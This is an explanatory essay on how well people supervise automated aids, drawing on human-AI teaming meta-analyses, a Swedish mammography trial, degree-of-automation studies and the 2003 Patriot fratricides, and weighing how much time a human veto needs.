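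*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports a baggage-screening experiment with a 95%-reliable aid in which false alarms did no more damage than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's aid gave false alarms at an extreme rate, so their result may not apply to good equipment. Whether users can check an alarm probably matters too. Schuler's meta-analysis found that people checked the automation's output more often when it was less accurate. Misses may also have prompted more checking than false alarms did, though the difference was not statistically significant.

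Compliance is also lost outside the laboratory, in hospitals. *Alert fatigue*, published by the U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), explains that most alerts from systems for ordering drugs and tests have no clinical importance. Clinicians learn to ignore them, and then also ignore the few that warn of serious harm.

An air-defence operator can choose not to comply with the system by refusing to fire at a track it labels hostile. The operator has less choice about relying on it, because when a Patriot reports no threat, as at Dhahran, its crew has no raw view of the sky to check instead.

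### How real pairs compare with the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley measured how much of the theoretical benefit people actually obtain. In three experiments, 113 volunteers judged whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. A computer aid with a d′ of 3 gave its own answer first. The volunteers knew that it was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether they had been right themselves. The aid's errors were independent of theirs by design, so the ideal pair would have reached

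d′ of the pair = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

The volunteers were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have reached 93% by copying the aid and roughly 96% by combining its judgments perfectly with their own. The aid raised their d′ by 0.54, but this was still 1.00 below perfect combination and 0.29 below what they would have achieved by deferring to whichever was better, the volunteer or the aid. In two of the experiments the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, which the volunteers seem to have ignored.

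Bartlett and McCarley's best explanation is that people moved their own threshold in the direction of the aid's advice, but only about half as far as they should have. They under-used the aid, which is the opposite of the automation bias that worries critics of Patriot. The two can coexist, because someone who gives every piece of advice half its proper weight will still follow some of the wrong advice. People may be better at combining judgements with each other than with an aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people came substantially closer to the ideal than people paired with automation.

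Judging dots on a screen is unlike most jobs, but evidence from a wider range of tasks supports the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose between set options, as an operator does when responding to a hostile label.

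The outcome depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team used the same experimental design with different tasks and got both results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
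| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. This is a problem for supervision, because designers usually automate a judgement when a machine is better at it than people. If Patriot's software classifies ordinary tracks better than its operators would, then letting them overrule it freely could make the classifications less accurate.

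Supporters of supervision can reply that they want a person there for the unusual tracks, and that an average over ordinary cases is weak evidence about those. They can also reply, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, that where law or ethics rules out full automation, the useful comparison is with people working alone. The aid helps in that comparison. Both replies are fair, but the first needs evidence that operators can limit their interventions to the cases where they know better.

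The pattern has held for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Pairs that divided the work did better than pairs in which both judged the same thing, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

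Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such averages are too pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only ten. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Results tended to be better with feedback, but the evidence was tentative. The clearest result was that people who received explanations from the AI but no feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31).

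No experiment in that set varied only the feedback, and Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers performed worse than their aid despite getting feedback on every image. Feedback may therefore be necessary but not enough. It is also scarce in missile defence, where a crew sees few real missiles and may never learn that a track it dismissed was a real missile.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest favourable evidence from real work comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers.

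With AI support, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so they had not merely lowered their threshold for suspecting cancer. These rates correspond to a rise in sensitivity (d′) from about 2.8 to 3.0. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though chance could explain that difference.

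This success concerns a rare condition, so low base rates do not by themselves make an aid useless. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of radiologists with AI support. Of the women screened, they recalled 2.2% and found cancer in 0.61%, so nearly three in four recalls were false alarms. Screening can tolerate that many false alarms because recalled women have more tests before any treatment.

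The trial did not include a group whose scans the AI read alone, so its results don't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. They do show that reading with AI support can be better than reading by two trained people working in the usual way. Unlike in most of the laboratory experiments, the software divided the work as well as giving advice, and the readers were specialists.

The radiologists also had time to look again. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, most organised European programmes usually hold a consensus or arbitration process when two readers disagree or when both suspect cancer. A radiologist who doubts the software can reopen the image, compare it with earlier scans and ask a colleague. Such checks could have helped the Tornado's crew only within about a minute of the label appearing.

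## Whether less authority limits the harm when automation fails

If designers cannot make an aid reliable enough, they can still limit what it can do. A classifier that only informs a crew cannot fire a weapon, so its mistakes ought to do less damage than those of a system that picks the target or launches the missile. Some safety standards set less strict requirements for software that only advises, for the same reason.

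Experimenters have tested the idea by varying the degree of automation, which is how much of the work of sensing, deciding and acting the machine does. This is not quite the same as authority. For example, THAAD, a U.S. Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles, does most of this work but has little authority. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes it as automating the gathering of information, its analysis and the choice of action to a fairly high level, but leaving a person in control of carrying the action out.

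### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were looking for what Wickens had called the lumberjack effect, after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall". Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that more automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

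The 2014 team ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and used Kendall's tau to measure how well that ranking matched the ranking of the results. Tau is 1 if the results always rise with the degree of automation, −1 if they always fall and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
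| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The results fit the prediction, though the fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The team found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. This finding undercut an older recommendation that designers choose a medium level of automation.

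The trade-off was steepest between automation that helps people analyse a situation and automation that helps them choose an action, or chooses for them. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team attributed this to people keeping a better grasp of the situation when they choose their own actions, much as they remember words better when they produce the words themselves. They advised designers who worry about failures to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

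The evidence for the boundary is weaker than a tau of −0.90 suggests. The team's results for individual experiments show that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Tau also measures how consistently results move in one direction, not how far, so a small loss can count as much as a disastrous one. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

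"Breakdown" here also meant only that the automation stopped and people had to do its job by hand. It didn't include a system that keeps running and shows a wrong label, which is a Patriot crew's worst problem.

### An answer or the material for one

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe two experiments that come closer to that problem. In 1990 Crocoll and Coury had people identify and engage targets in an air-defence task with an imperfect aid. The aid either reported a target's status or recommended an identification. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status reports.

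Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman built a more realistic version in 2007. Participants saw a map of a battlefield with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it, with one of four kinds of help:

| Aid | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them |
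| Low decision support | Every possible pairing, ranked from best to worst |
| Medium decision support | The three best pairings |
| High decision support | The single best pairing |

The decision aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the aids were right, decision support sped up decisions and improved accuracy more than the information aid did, and the improvement in accuracy grew as the aid narrowed the options. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of decision support, but not with the information aid. The fall was larger with the 80% aids than with the 60% aids, probably because people who rarely see errors are less prepared for them.

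Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think the information aid did less harm because it left the raw data in view and did not say which option was best, so people still had to weigh the options themselves. Even the mildest decision aid, a ranked list of all the options, removed that protection.

All four aids had the same authority, since the participant always made the final choice. The difference in harm came from what the aid showed people, and a rule requiring human approval would not have changed that. Patriot's "hostile" label formally counts as analysis, but it leaves a crew with little to decide if the rules allow them to fire in self-defence. In practice, the label may work more like Rovira's single best pairing than like her table of distances.

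### The dispute over realistic work

Most of this evidence comes from simplified tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that it applied to real tasks. In their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned whether levels of automation gave designers of complex systems any useful guidance.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a later test of the lumberjack effect in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight crews of professional operators worked with software that guided them through operating procedures. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, from doing every step by hand to leaving most of the procedure to the software.

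Skraaning and Jamieson later described the scenarios in more detail. A crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could solve the problem by closing a second valve, called a block valve. A further disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve matter again, because it could let coolant escape.

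The degree of automation made no statistically significant difference to how quickly or how well the crews responded. Their situation awareness seemed to improve with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. However, the operators said they felt more out of touch with more automation.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, mainly because the valve had failed while the procedure software kept working. Software that helps people manage faults might well help them manage a stuck valve. A proper test would have required the software to stop or to recommend a wrong step.

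They also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators had rated the importance of various plant readings, and the experimenters compared the ratings with experts' judgements. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the study had not measured routine performance, and that the operators' own complaints deserved more weight.

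Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objection about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The larger analysis still found no effect, although they put its statistical power at 94%, meaning that it would probably have detected an effect of the size they were looking for. This answers that objection well, but more data about broken valves cannot show how crews respond to wrong advice.

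In 2024 a journal devoted a special issue to what counts as an automation failure, with a main article by Skraaning and Jamieson followed by fifteen commentaries. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experimenters nearly always used one kind of failure, a sudden and unexplained loss of function. They proposed adding systemic failures, such as a faulty sensor giving bad data to a computer that otherwise works, and breakdowns in how people and automation interact, such as modes hidden from the operator.

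Mica Endsley, who developed the most widely used account of situation awareness, wrote the sharpest response. She sided with Jamieson and Skraaning on the main objection, accepting that a stuck valve was a realistic failure, but agreed with the rest of Wickens and colleagues' criticism. She added that crews would have expected a fault after the first scenario and had no competing task to distract them. She also pointed to aviation accidents in which experienced crews had lost track of what the automation was doing.

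Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews had faced several problems at once, and that the block-valve solution was far from obvious, since crews differed in whether and when they found it. They also argued that the lumberjack effect was supposed to be general, so its supporters could not defend it by listing special conditions. Endsley saw the effect as probabilistic, so a few contrary studies would not refute it.

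The accidents Endsley cites show that the problem exists outside the laboratory. They don't show that more automation makes it more common, because nobody counted the flights on which a crew with the same automation recovered. Her reply about probability is reasonable, but it makes the lumberjack effect less useful as a design rule. If workload, displays and training determine whether more automation does harm, designers need to know about them as well as the degree of automation.

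The special issue did not settle what counts as a failure. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, notes that the word usually means falling short of an accepted standard, which leaves open who sets the standard and whether "the system" includes its operators and their organisation. In the loss of the Tornado, Patriot's software apparently worked as designed, so the automation did not fail on a narrow definition, but it clearly failed on a broader one because it labelled a returning jet as a missile.

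Chiou doubts that researchers need to agree on one definition, but thinks a list of failure types could still help people who test systems. Such a list has already shown that few experiments on driving automation use systemic failures. Skraaning and Jamieson report that Kanaan and Donmez found only two in their review. Yet Iran described a systemic failure after Flight 752, in which a misaligned missile unit showed the aircraft in the wrong place on the screen.

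Neither side has shown what more automation does to an air-defence crew. The 2014 meta-analysis makes a trade-off likely in simplified tasks but does not give its size. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that the trade-off need not appear when trained crews deal with faulty equipment and the software keeps working. For wrong labels, the experiments by Crocoll and Coury and by Rovira and colleagues are still the better guide, although they did not test working missile crews.

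*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested people who had two aids for preventing conflicts between aircraft. One highlighted aircraft that might come too close, and the other automated more of the task. The results suggest that correct highlighting can help people notice when the more powerful aid has failed. When both aids failed, people noticed less, apparently because they were relying on the highlights to tell them where to look, so even an aid that only provides information can do harm.

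The trade-off is also untested for much of the newest automation. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that generative AI can automate all four stages at once for users with no special training, and that nobody yet knows whether the lumberjack effect will be weaker, stronger or of a different kind.

### An approval that nobody meant to give

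Withholding authority prevents accidents in which the machine acts alone, but it does much less to prevent those in which a person acts on what the machine has shown. The West Point cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one, although the AI could only advise them. The crews of the Gettysburg and the Vincennes fired on aircraft that their equipment had not labelled hostile.

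Patriot's second shootdown of 2003 shows how an approval step can fail. After the loss of the Tornado, the launchers were on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system fired.

Then radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, found no missile and hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18.

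The new arrangement had reduced the system's authority, and a person gave the order that released the missile, but he either did not know or did not remember what the order would do. An army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch, a recommendation Hawley thought unfair.

The approval failed here because its meaning depended on a setting that the tactical director did not have in mind. An approval can also lose its value through repetition, as when people click through an AI agent's permission requests. In both cases the rules still require a human decision, so an inspector reading them would find nothing missing.

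The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved the particular shot. This would have protected friendly aircraft from being shot down by mistake, but Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request approval. In his view the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the war provided no evidence of what harm the restriction might have done.

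### The dangerous middle ground

If limiting the automation's authority gives only partial protection, designers could instead make it so reliable that safety no longer depends on a supervisor. The alternative is what Hawley calls the "dangerous middle ground", where automation is good enough that people stop practising and checking, but not good enough to do without them. The phrase comes from *The Design of Future Things*, a 2007 book by the design researcher Donald Norman.

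The simple formula for two judges shows why partial improvement can be dangerous. The figures below are invented. The first row repeats the earlier example of a crew that approves one in ten wrong labels. In the other rows, the software has improved and the crew has stopped checking.

| Friendly aircraft that the software mislabels | Wrong labels that the crew approves | Wrong shots per 10,000 friendly aircraft |
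|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 500 | All | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | All | 1 |

In the second row, the software makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the number of wrong shots doubles. In the third, the software is so much better that losing the supervisor's help hardly matters. The damage from complacency is limited because, at worst, a crew approves every wrong label, while there is no such limit on how much the software can improve. The second row shows what could happen and is not a forecast, since real crews would probably not stop checking completely after a fivefold improvement.

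A theoretical model supports part of this argument. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers people who overestimate how independent an AI's advice is of their own information, as radiologists did in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. In the model, an AI whose ability is above a certain threshold makes better decisions alone than a person does with its help. That threshold is usually clearly higher than the person's own ability, but it drops to the person's level if the two rely on nearly the same information.

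A Patriot operator whose only source of information is the display is close to that last case. On this reasoning, such an operator would stop being useful once the software became the better judge. The model also implies that people would stay useful for longer if training or display design helped them separate what the AI adds from what they already know. But its threshold concerns the quality of decisions, not whether a state should let a machine decide to kill.

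In 2017, Hawley expected air defence to stay in the middle ground for the foreseeable future. Classifiers have improved since then, but too little information is public to tell whether air defence is still there.

### What driving can show

Cars offer the best evidence on the choice between supervised and unsupervised automation, because both kinds are on the road. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. In 2017 Hawley predicted that such handovers would be "problematic". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

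Waymo's driverless cars have no one at the wheel to take over. In its own analyses, the company has found that they have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. Hawley had also warned that the safety benefits of self-driving cars might be "very long in coming", but Waymo's cars already provide them on the roads where they drive.

Waymo's record shows that a machine can do better than people at a dangerous job without someone ready to correct it at every moment. This is encouraging for people who want to move beyond partial automation by improving the machine, but it does not show that removing the driver made the cars safer. Waymo's cars differ from ordinary cars with partial automation in their sensors, software and the places they drive, and the findings on the two kinds of car use different comparisons. A fair test would put the same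 software on the same roads with and without a supervising driver.

Brittleness has not disappeared either. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

The same approach would probably help less in combat. When a car's software can't interpret a situation, the car can often slow down or stop, which is usually safer than continuing. A missile battery has no equally safe choice, because holding fire may let a missile through. Other drivers seldom try to deceive a car's sensors, but an enemy has a strong incentive to jam a radar or make a missile look like something else. An enemy can also study the software's mistakes and cause them on purpose, so an error rate that is low in peacetime may rise in war.

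Waymo and Patriot also gain experience at different rates. Waymo's cars encounter pedestrians, junctions and bad drivers every day, and its engineers usually learn quickly whether the car did the right thing. Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 war. An army could go years without a real attack, then face a new missile that its software had never encountered.

Some military tasks are more like Waymo's than others. When many ballistic missiles arrive together and no friendly aircraft are nearby, the targets are distinctive and a wrong label is unlikely to kill anyone on the defender's side. Even Hawley wants a high level of automation in that situation.

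## How much time a human veto needs

An operator who doubts a label has to act on that doubt before the shot becomes irreversible. Whether there is time depends on the threat, the equipment and the people the operator must consult. A simple budget brings these together:

Time to spare = time until action is useless − time to detect, display, understand, consult and act

If the answer is negative, the operator has a veto only on paper.

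How long a Patriot crew has to act depends on the system's mode. In semi-automatic mode, the crew can deliberate until an interceptor could no longer reach the incoming missile. In automatic mode, they have only until the system fires, plus however long they can still abort the interceptor in flight. For the same ballistic missile, a crew may therefore have three minutes to approve a shot but only a few seconds to veto one.

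### One incoming missile

Bertuccelli estimated how long each step of a Patriot engagement takes. Detecting a launch takes about 20 seconds. The crew then needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, predict where the missile will land and check that the target is not friendly. Choosing a launcher and sending data to the interceptor takes another 20 seconds. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile flies for three to four minutes, and an Al Hussein, a longer-range version of the Scud, for six to seven. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* lists Al Samouds but no Scuds among the weapons Iraq fired in 2003, so the shorter flight time is the better comparison for that war.

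These are round figures from slides for a university course, and nobody timed real crews to get them. They also leave out the interceptor's flight time, which the table assumes is 30 seconds.

| | Quick check (seconds) | Slow check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | 20 | 20 |
| Verify the target | 10 | 60 |
| Prepare the launch | 20 | 20 |
| Interceptor's flight (assumed) | 30 | 30 |
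| **Left over from a 3-minute flight** | **100** | **50** |
| Left over from a 4-minute flight | 160 | 110 |
| Left over from a 6-minute flight | 280 | 230 |

Even the worst case leaves 50 seconds, which may be enough for a quick call to headquarters if the missile is detected early. The calculation starts at the enemy missile's launch, and Bertuccelli allows 20 seconds for detection, assuming help from radar planes and other distant sensors. A battery that relies on its own radar detects the missile later and has less time. If the track appears 90 seconds before impact, a crew that verifies it in 10 seconds has 30 seconds to spare, but one that needs a minute is 20 seconds too late.

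The army trained crews to fire early, which also used up spare time. Firing early can leave time for a second shot if the first misses, but it means the crew decides when it knows least about the track, whose later movement might have shown that it was an aircraft.

### How long it takes to find a fault

Bertuccelli's range of 10 to 60 seconds is for a routine check. Working out that the display itself is wrong may take much longer. Nuclear engineers estimate this kind of delay with time-reliability curves, which show the chance of failing to diagnose a problem in the time available.

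The best-known curves come from Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983). They show the estimated chance that the control-room team has still not worked out what is wrong, depending on how long ago alarms made it obvious that there was a problem. The handbook has a standard curve and a more pessimistic one. Analysts use the pessimistic curve first, to find the errors that deserve closer study.

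| Time since the alarm | Chance of no correct diagnosis, standard curve | Chance on the pessimistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Near certain | Near certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

An analyst also has to subtract the time the remedy takes. If a reactor team has 15 minutes before damage begins and needs five of them to open valves, it has ten minutes to diagnose the problem and a one-in-ten chance of failing to do so.

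The evidence behind the curve is too weak to support its literal implication that a Patriot crew with one minute would never discover a wrong label, which would make supervising the system worthless. Guttmann and Swain relied largely on expert judgement, and they put an uncertainty factor of ten on either side of their standard figures for 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The true chance of failure at ten minutes could therefore be anything from one in 100 to near certainty. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, acknowledges that many conventional methods for estimating human error lack a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect its decisions.

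A reactor team also has to find one cause among many that could explain a pattern of alarms, while a Patriot crew mainly has to decide whether a track is a missile. People can sometimes make that kind of judgment quickly. The West Point cadets usually identified aircraft correctly after looking at them for seconds, and the captain of USS Sides judged Iran Air 655 correctly within a few minutes. But reactor teams have written procedures and several colleagues in the room, and they seldom believe that the fault they are diagnosing is about to kill them.

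So the handbook's numbers do not transfer to air defence. Their general pattern is more likely to, at least for faults that a crew has never practised. If finding an unfamiliar fault takes minutes, giving the crew 40 seconds instead of 20 may help very little. A crew that has seen the same fault many times in training may only need to recognise it, which is much faster.

### The loss of the F/A-18

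In the weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews in Kuwait kept seeing missiles that did not exist. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes what he saw as a television reporter living with one of their battalions. Soldiers in the operations centre were watching what looked like an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

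The crews had no way to practise handling false tracks because Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce them. Soldiers struggled to work out how they differed from real tracks. A Patriot battery in Jordan had met the problem before the war, but an internal army report found that its experience had not reached units in Kuwait.

By 2 April 2003 the battalion's Echo battery was deep inside Iraq. Intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads around Karbala, on the route to Baghdad. The battery's computer was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing, as they had wanted since the loss of the Tornado.

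Just after midnight, two F/A-18s near Karbala were heading back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to the official summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery on the ground identified a missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the fighting also identified a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

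The second battery was apparently Echo. According to Riggs's unnamed sources, its screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position, and the symbol did not resemble any of the earlier false tracks. With seconds left before the predicted impact, the tactical director at the command centre ordered the launchers to ready.

Breaking Defense explains that the order reconnected the launchers to the fire-control computer, which then sent them the command to fire. Echo's crew could have opened a page of flight data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the launchers fired before anyone had checked it.

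The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, detected the incoming fire and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. Two interceptors killed him. Echo's screen showed that an enemy missile had been destroyed, and the crew was briefly euphoric.

#### Conflicting accounts

According to the official summary, as the Washington Post reported it, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley and Riggs both say that it ordered the launchers to ready status. Their version is more convincing, partly because Hawley's team had read the inquiry documents, and someone writing a brief summary could easily describe an order that caused a launch as an order to launch. A military spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so senior officers may have rejected the reprimand that an army board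 recommended.

Accounts also differ on what the radars detected. According to the official summary, operators mistook the jet for a missile. In Hawley's account, the track was false and the interceptor found the jet by chance. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested that batteries close together were picking up each other's radar signals and creating false targets, which the system then associated with real aircraft. He added that the interceptors had changed course sharply to reach the jets, which fits Hawley's account better than the official one. Investigators could not settle the question by replaying the engagement because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

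If Postol was right, the agreement between the batteries was very weak evidence that their tracks were correct. Their radars could confirm each other's tracks because they covered the same airspace, but their closeness may also have caused the error they agreed on.

#### Why the second look failed

Commanders had put the pause in the wrong place. Crews could check a track for as long as the launchers were on standby, but there was no pause between "ready" and "fire", although the tactical director seems to have expected one. Somebody therefore had to examine the flight data before the order to bring the launchers to "ready", but people who thought they were only preparing to fire had no reason to finish that check first.

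The crews could still have aborted the interceptors in flight, but an interceptor averaging a kilometre a second covers 20 kilometres in 20 seconds. In that time, someone at Echo or the command centre would have had to open the data, notice the target's speed, reject what several screens showed and abort the interceptor, while believing that the target was about to hit Echo. This supports Hawley's view that the army board's criticism showed hindsight bias. Seck reported in *Five minutes of chaos* that when USS Gettysburg fired on its own side's jets in 2024, commanders also saw the loss coming too late to prevent it.

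About 100 miles to the south that night, another battery, Alpha, was watching White's wingman as an unknown track when the symbol changed to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers waited to look more closely at the flight data, and the wingman survived.

Alpha and Echo belonged to the same battalion and faced the same kind of false label a short time apart. Alpha was further to the rear and had more time, so the comparison is some of the best available evidence that more time can make a human veto effective. But it is only one comparison, and it depends on anonymous sources. Alpha's officers may also have been more sceptical than Echo's, and they may have found it easier to wait because the missile did not appear to be heading for them.

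### The price of asking permission

Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, told the Los Angeles Times that crews who could not tell a missile from an aircraft needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". Trench Art reports that commanders soon barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, and that the Air Force began requiring its controllers to approve each shot.

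Requiring approval adds a consultation to the time budget. With a slow check and a missile flight time of three minutes, the battery has 50 seconds to reach a controller, describe the track and get an answer. The controller may have a much better view of the friendly aircraft in the area, so the call is worth making if it gets through. But Echo lost contact with its own command centre the day after White's death, and a battery that needs permission to fire has no defence when its radio fails.

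Hawley, who thought ballistic missiles often left too little time for such a call, wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

A rough comparison suggests that delaying shots for human approval could cause more deaths than it prevents. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed three people, and the Scud that hit the barracks at Dhahran in 1991 killed 28. A rule that prevented both shootdowns but let one such missile through would lead to about nine deaths for every one it prevented. Riggs reports that the army credited Patriot's first interception of the 2003 war with protecting 4,000 soldiers. These figures are a reason not to delay every shot, but they do not show that waiting for approval would have made any particular shot too late.

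Sometimes waiting does no harm. Arms Control Today reports that Patriot batteries did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. A crew that can trust the predicted impact point does not need to rush a decision about a missile heading for empty desert. Echo's false track was dangerous partly because its predicted impact point was the battery itself, which removed the easiest reason to wait.

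### Many missiles at once

A crew that can approve one shot in time may still be unable to approve 20. If a missile's flight takes three minutes, subtracting the time for detection, launch preparation and the interceptor's assumed flight leaves 110 seconds for verification. A crew that checks tracks one after another could verify 11 missiles in time to intercept them if each check took 10 seconds, but only one if each took 60.

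This is why Hawley accepts automatic mode for mass attacks. He also worries about operators who are "too closely on-the-loop", who trust the automation too little and interfere so often that it cannot keep up. In a large attack, such a crew could cause more deaths than a crew that let the machine fire.

The Defense Science Board wanted more human control, but it expected future wars to be harder than the one in Iraq, with Patriot defending against missiles and aircraft at the same time. Human judgement is more valuable in those conditions because there are more aircraft to confuse with missiles, but there is also less time for it.

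Large missile salvos now occur in real conflicts. Iran fired roughly 180 to 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on the evening of 1 October 2024. In 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* described the army's air defenders as facing the largest air and missile defence fight in American history.

Drones leave more time for a veto than ballistic missiles do, but they add to the crew's work. CENTCOM (2026) reported that Iran launched a ballistic missile at Kuwait on 27 May, hours after launching five attack drones in and near the Strait of Hormuz. American and Kuwaiti forces intercepted all of them. A propeller-driven drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes more than half an hour to cover 100 kilometres, leaving plenty of time to consult a headquarters. But drones fly more like aircraft than ballistic missiles do, and crews may have to distinguish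 them from friendly traffic while also watching for a missile that arrives in three minutes. The Kuwaiti pilot suspected of shooting down three American F-15Es in March was responding to drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*.

The May attack was small and spread over hours, so a crew could have handled it one decision at a time. Little public information exists about how often crews used automatic fire in the heavier fighting of 2026, or how many wrong labels they rejected. The fighting therefore confirms that the pressure is real, but it doesn't show which mode performed better under it.

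The day after White's death, Echo's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire on its own. According to Riggs's sources, its commanders did not trust the system enough to fire, and the tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

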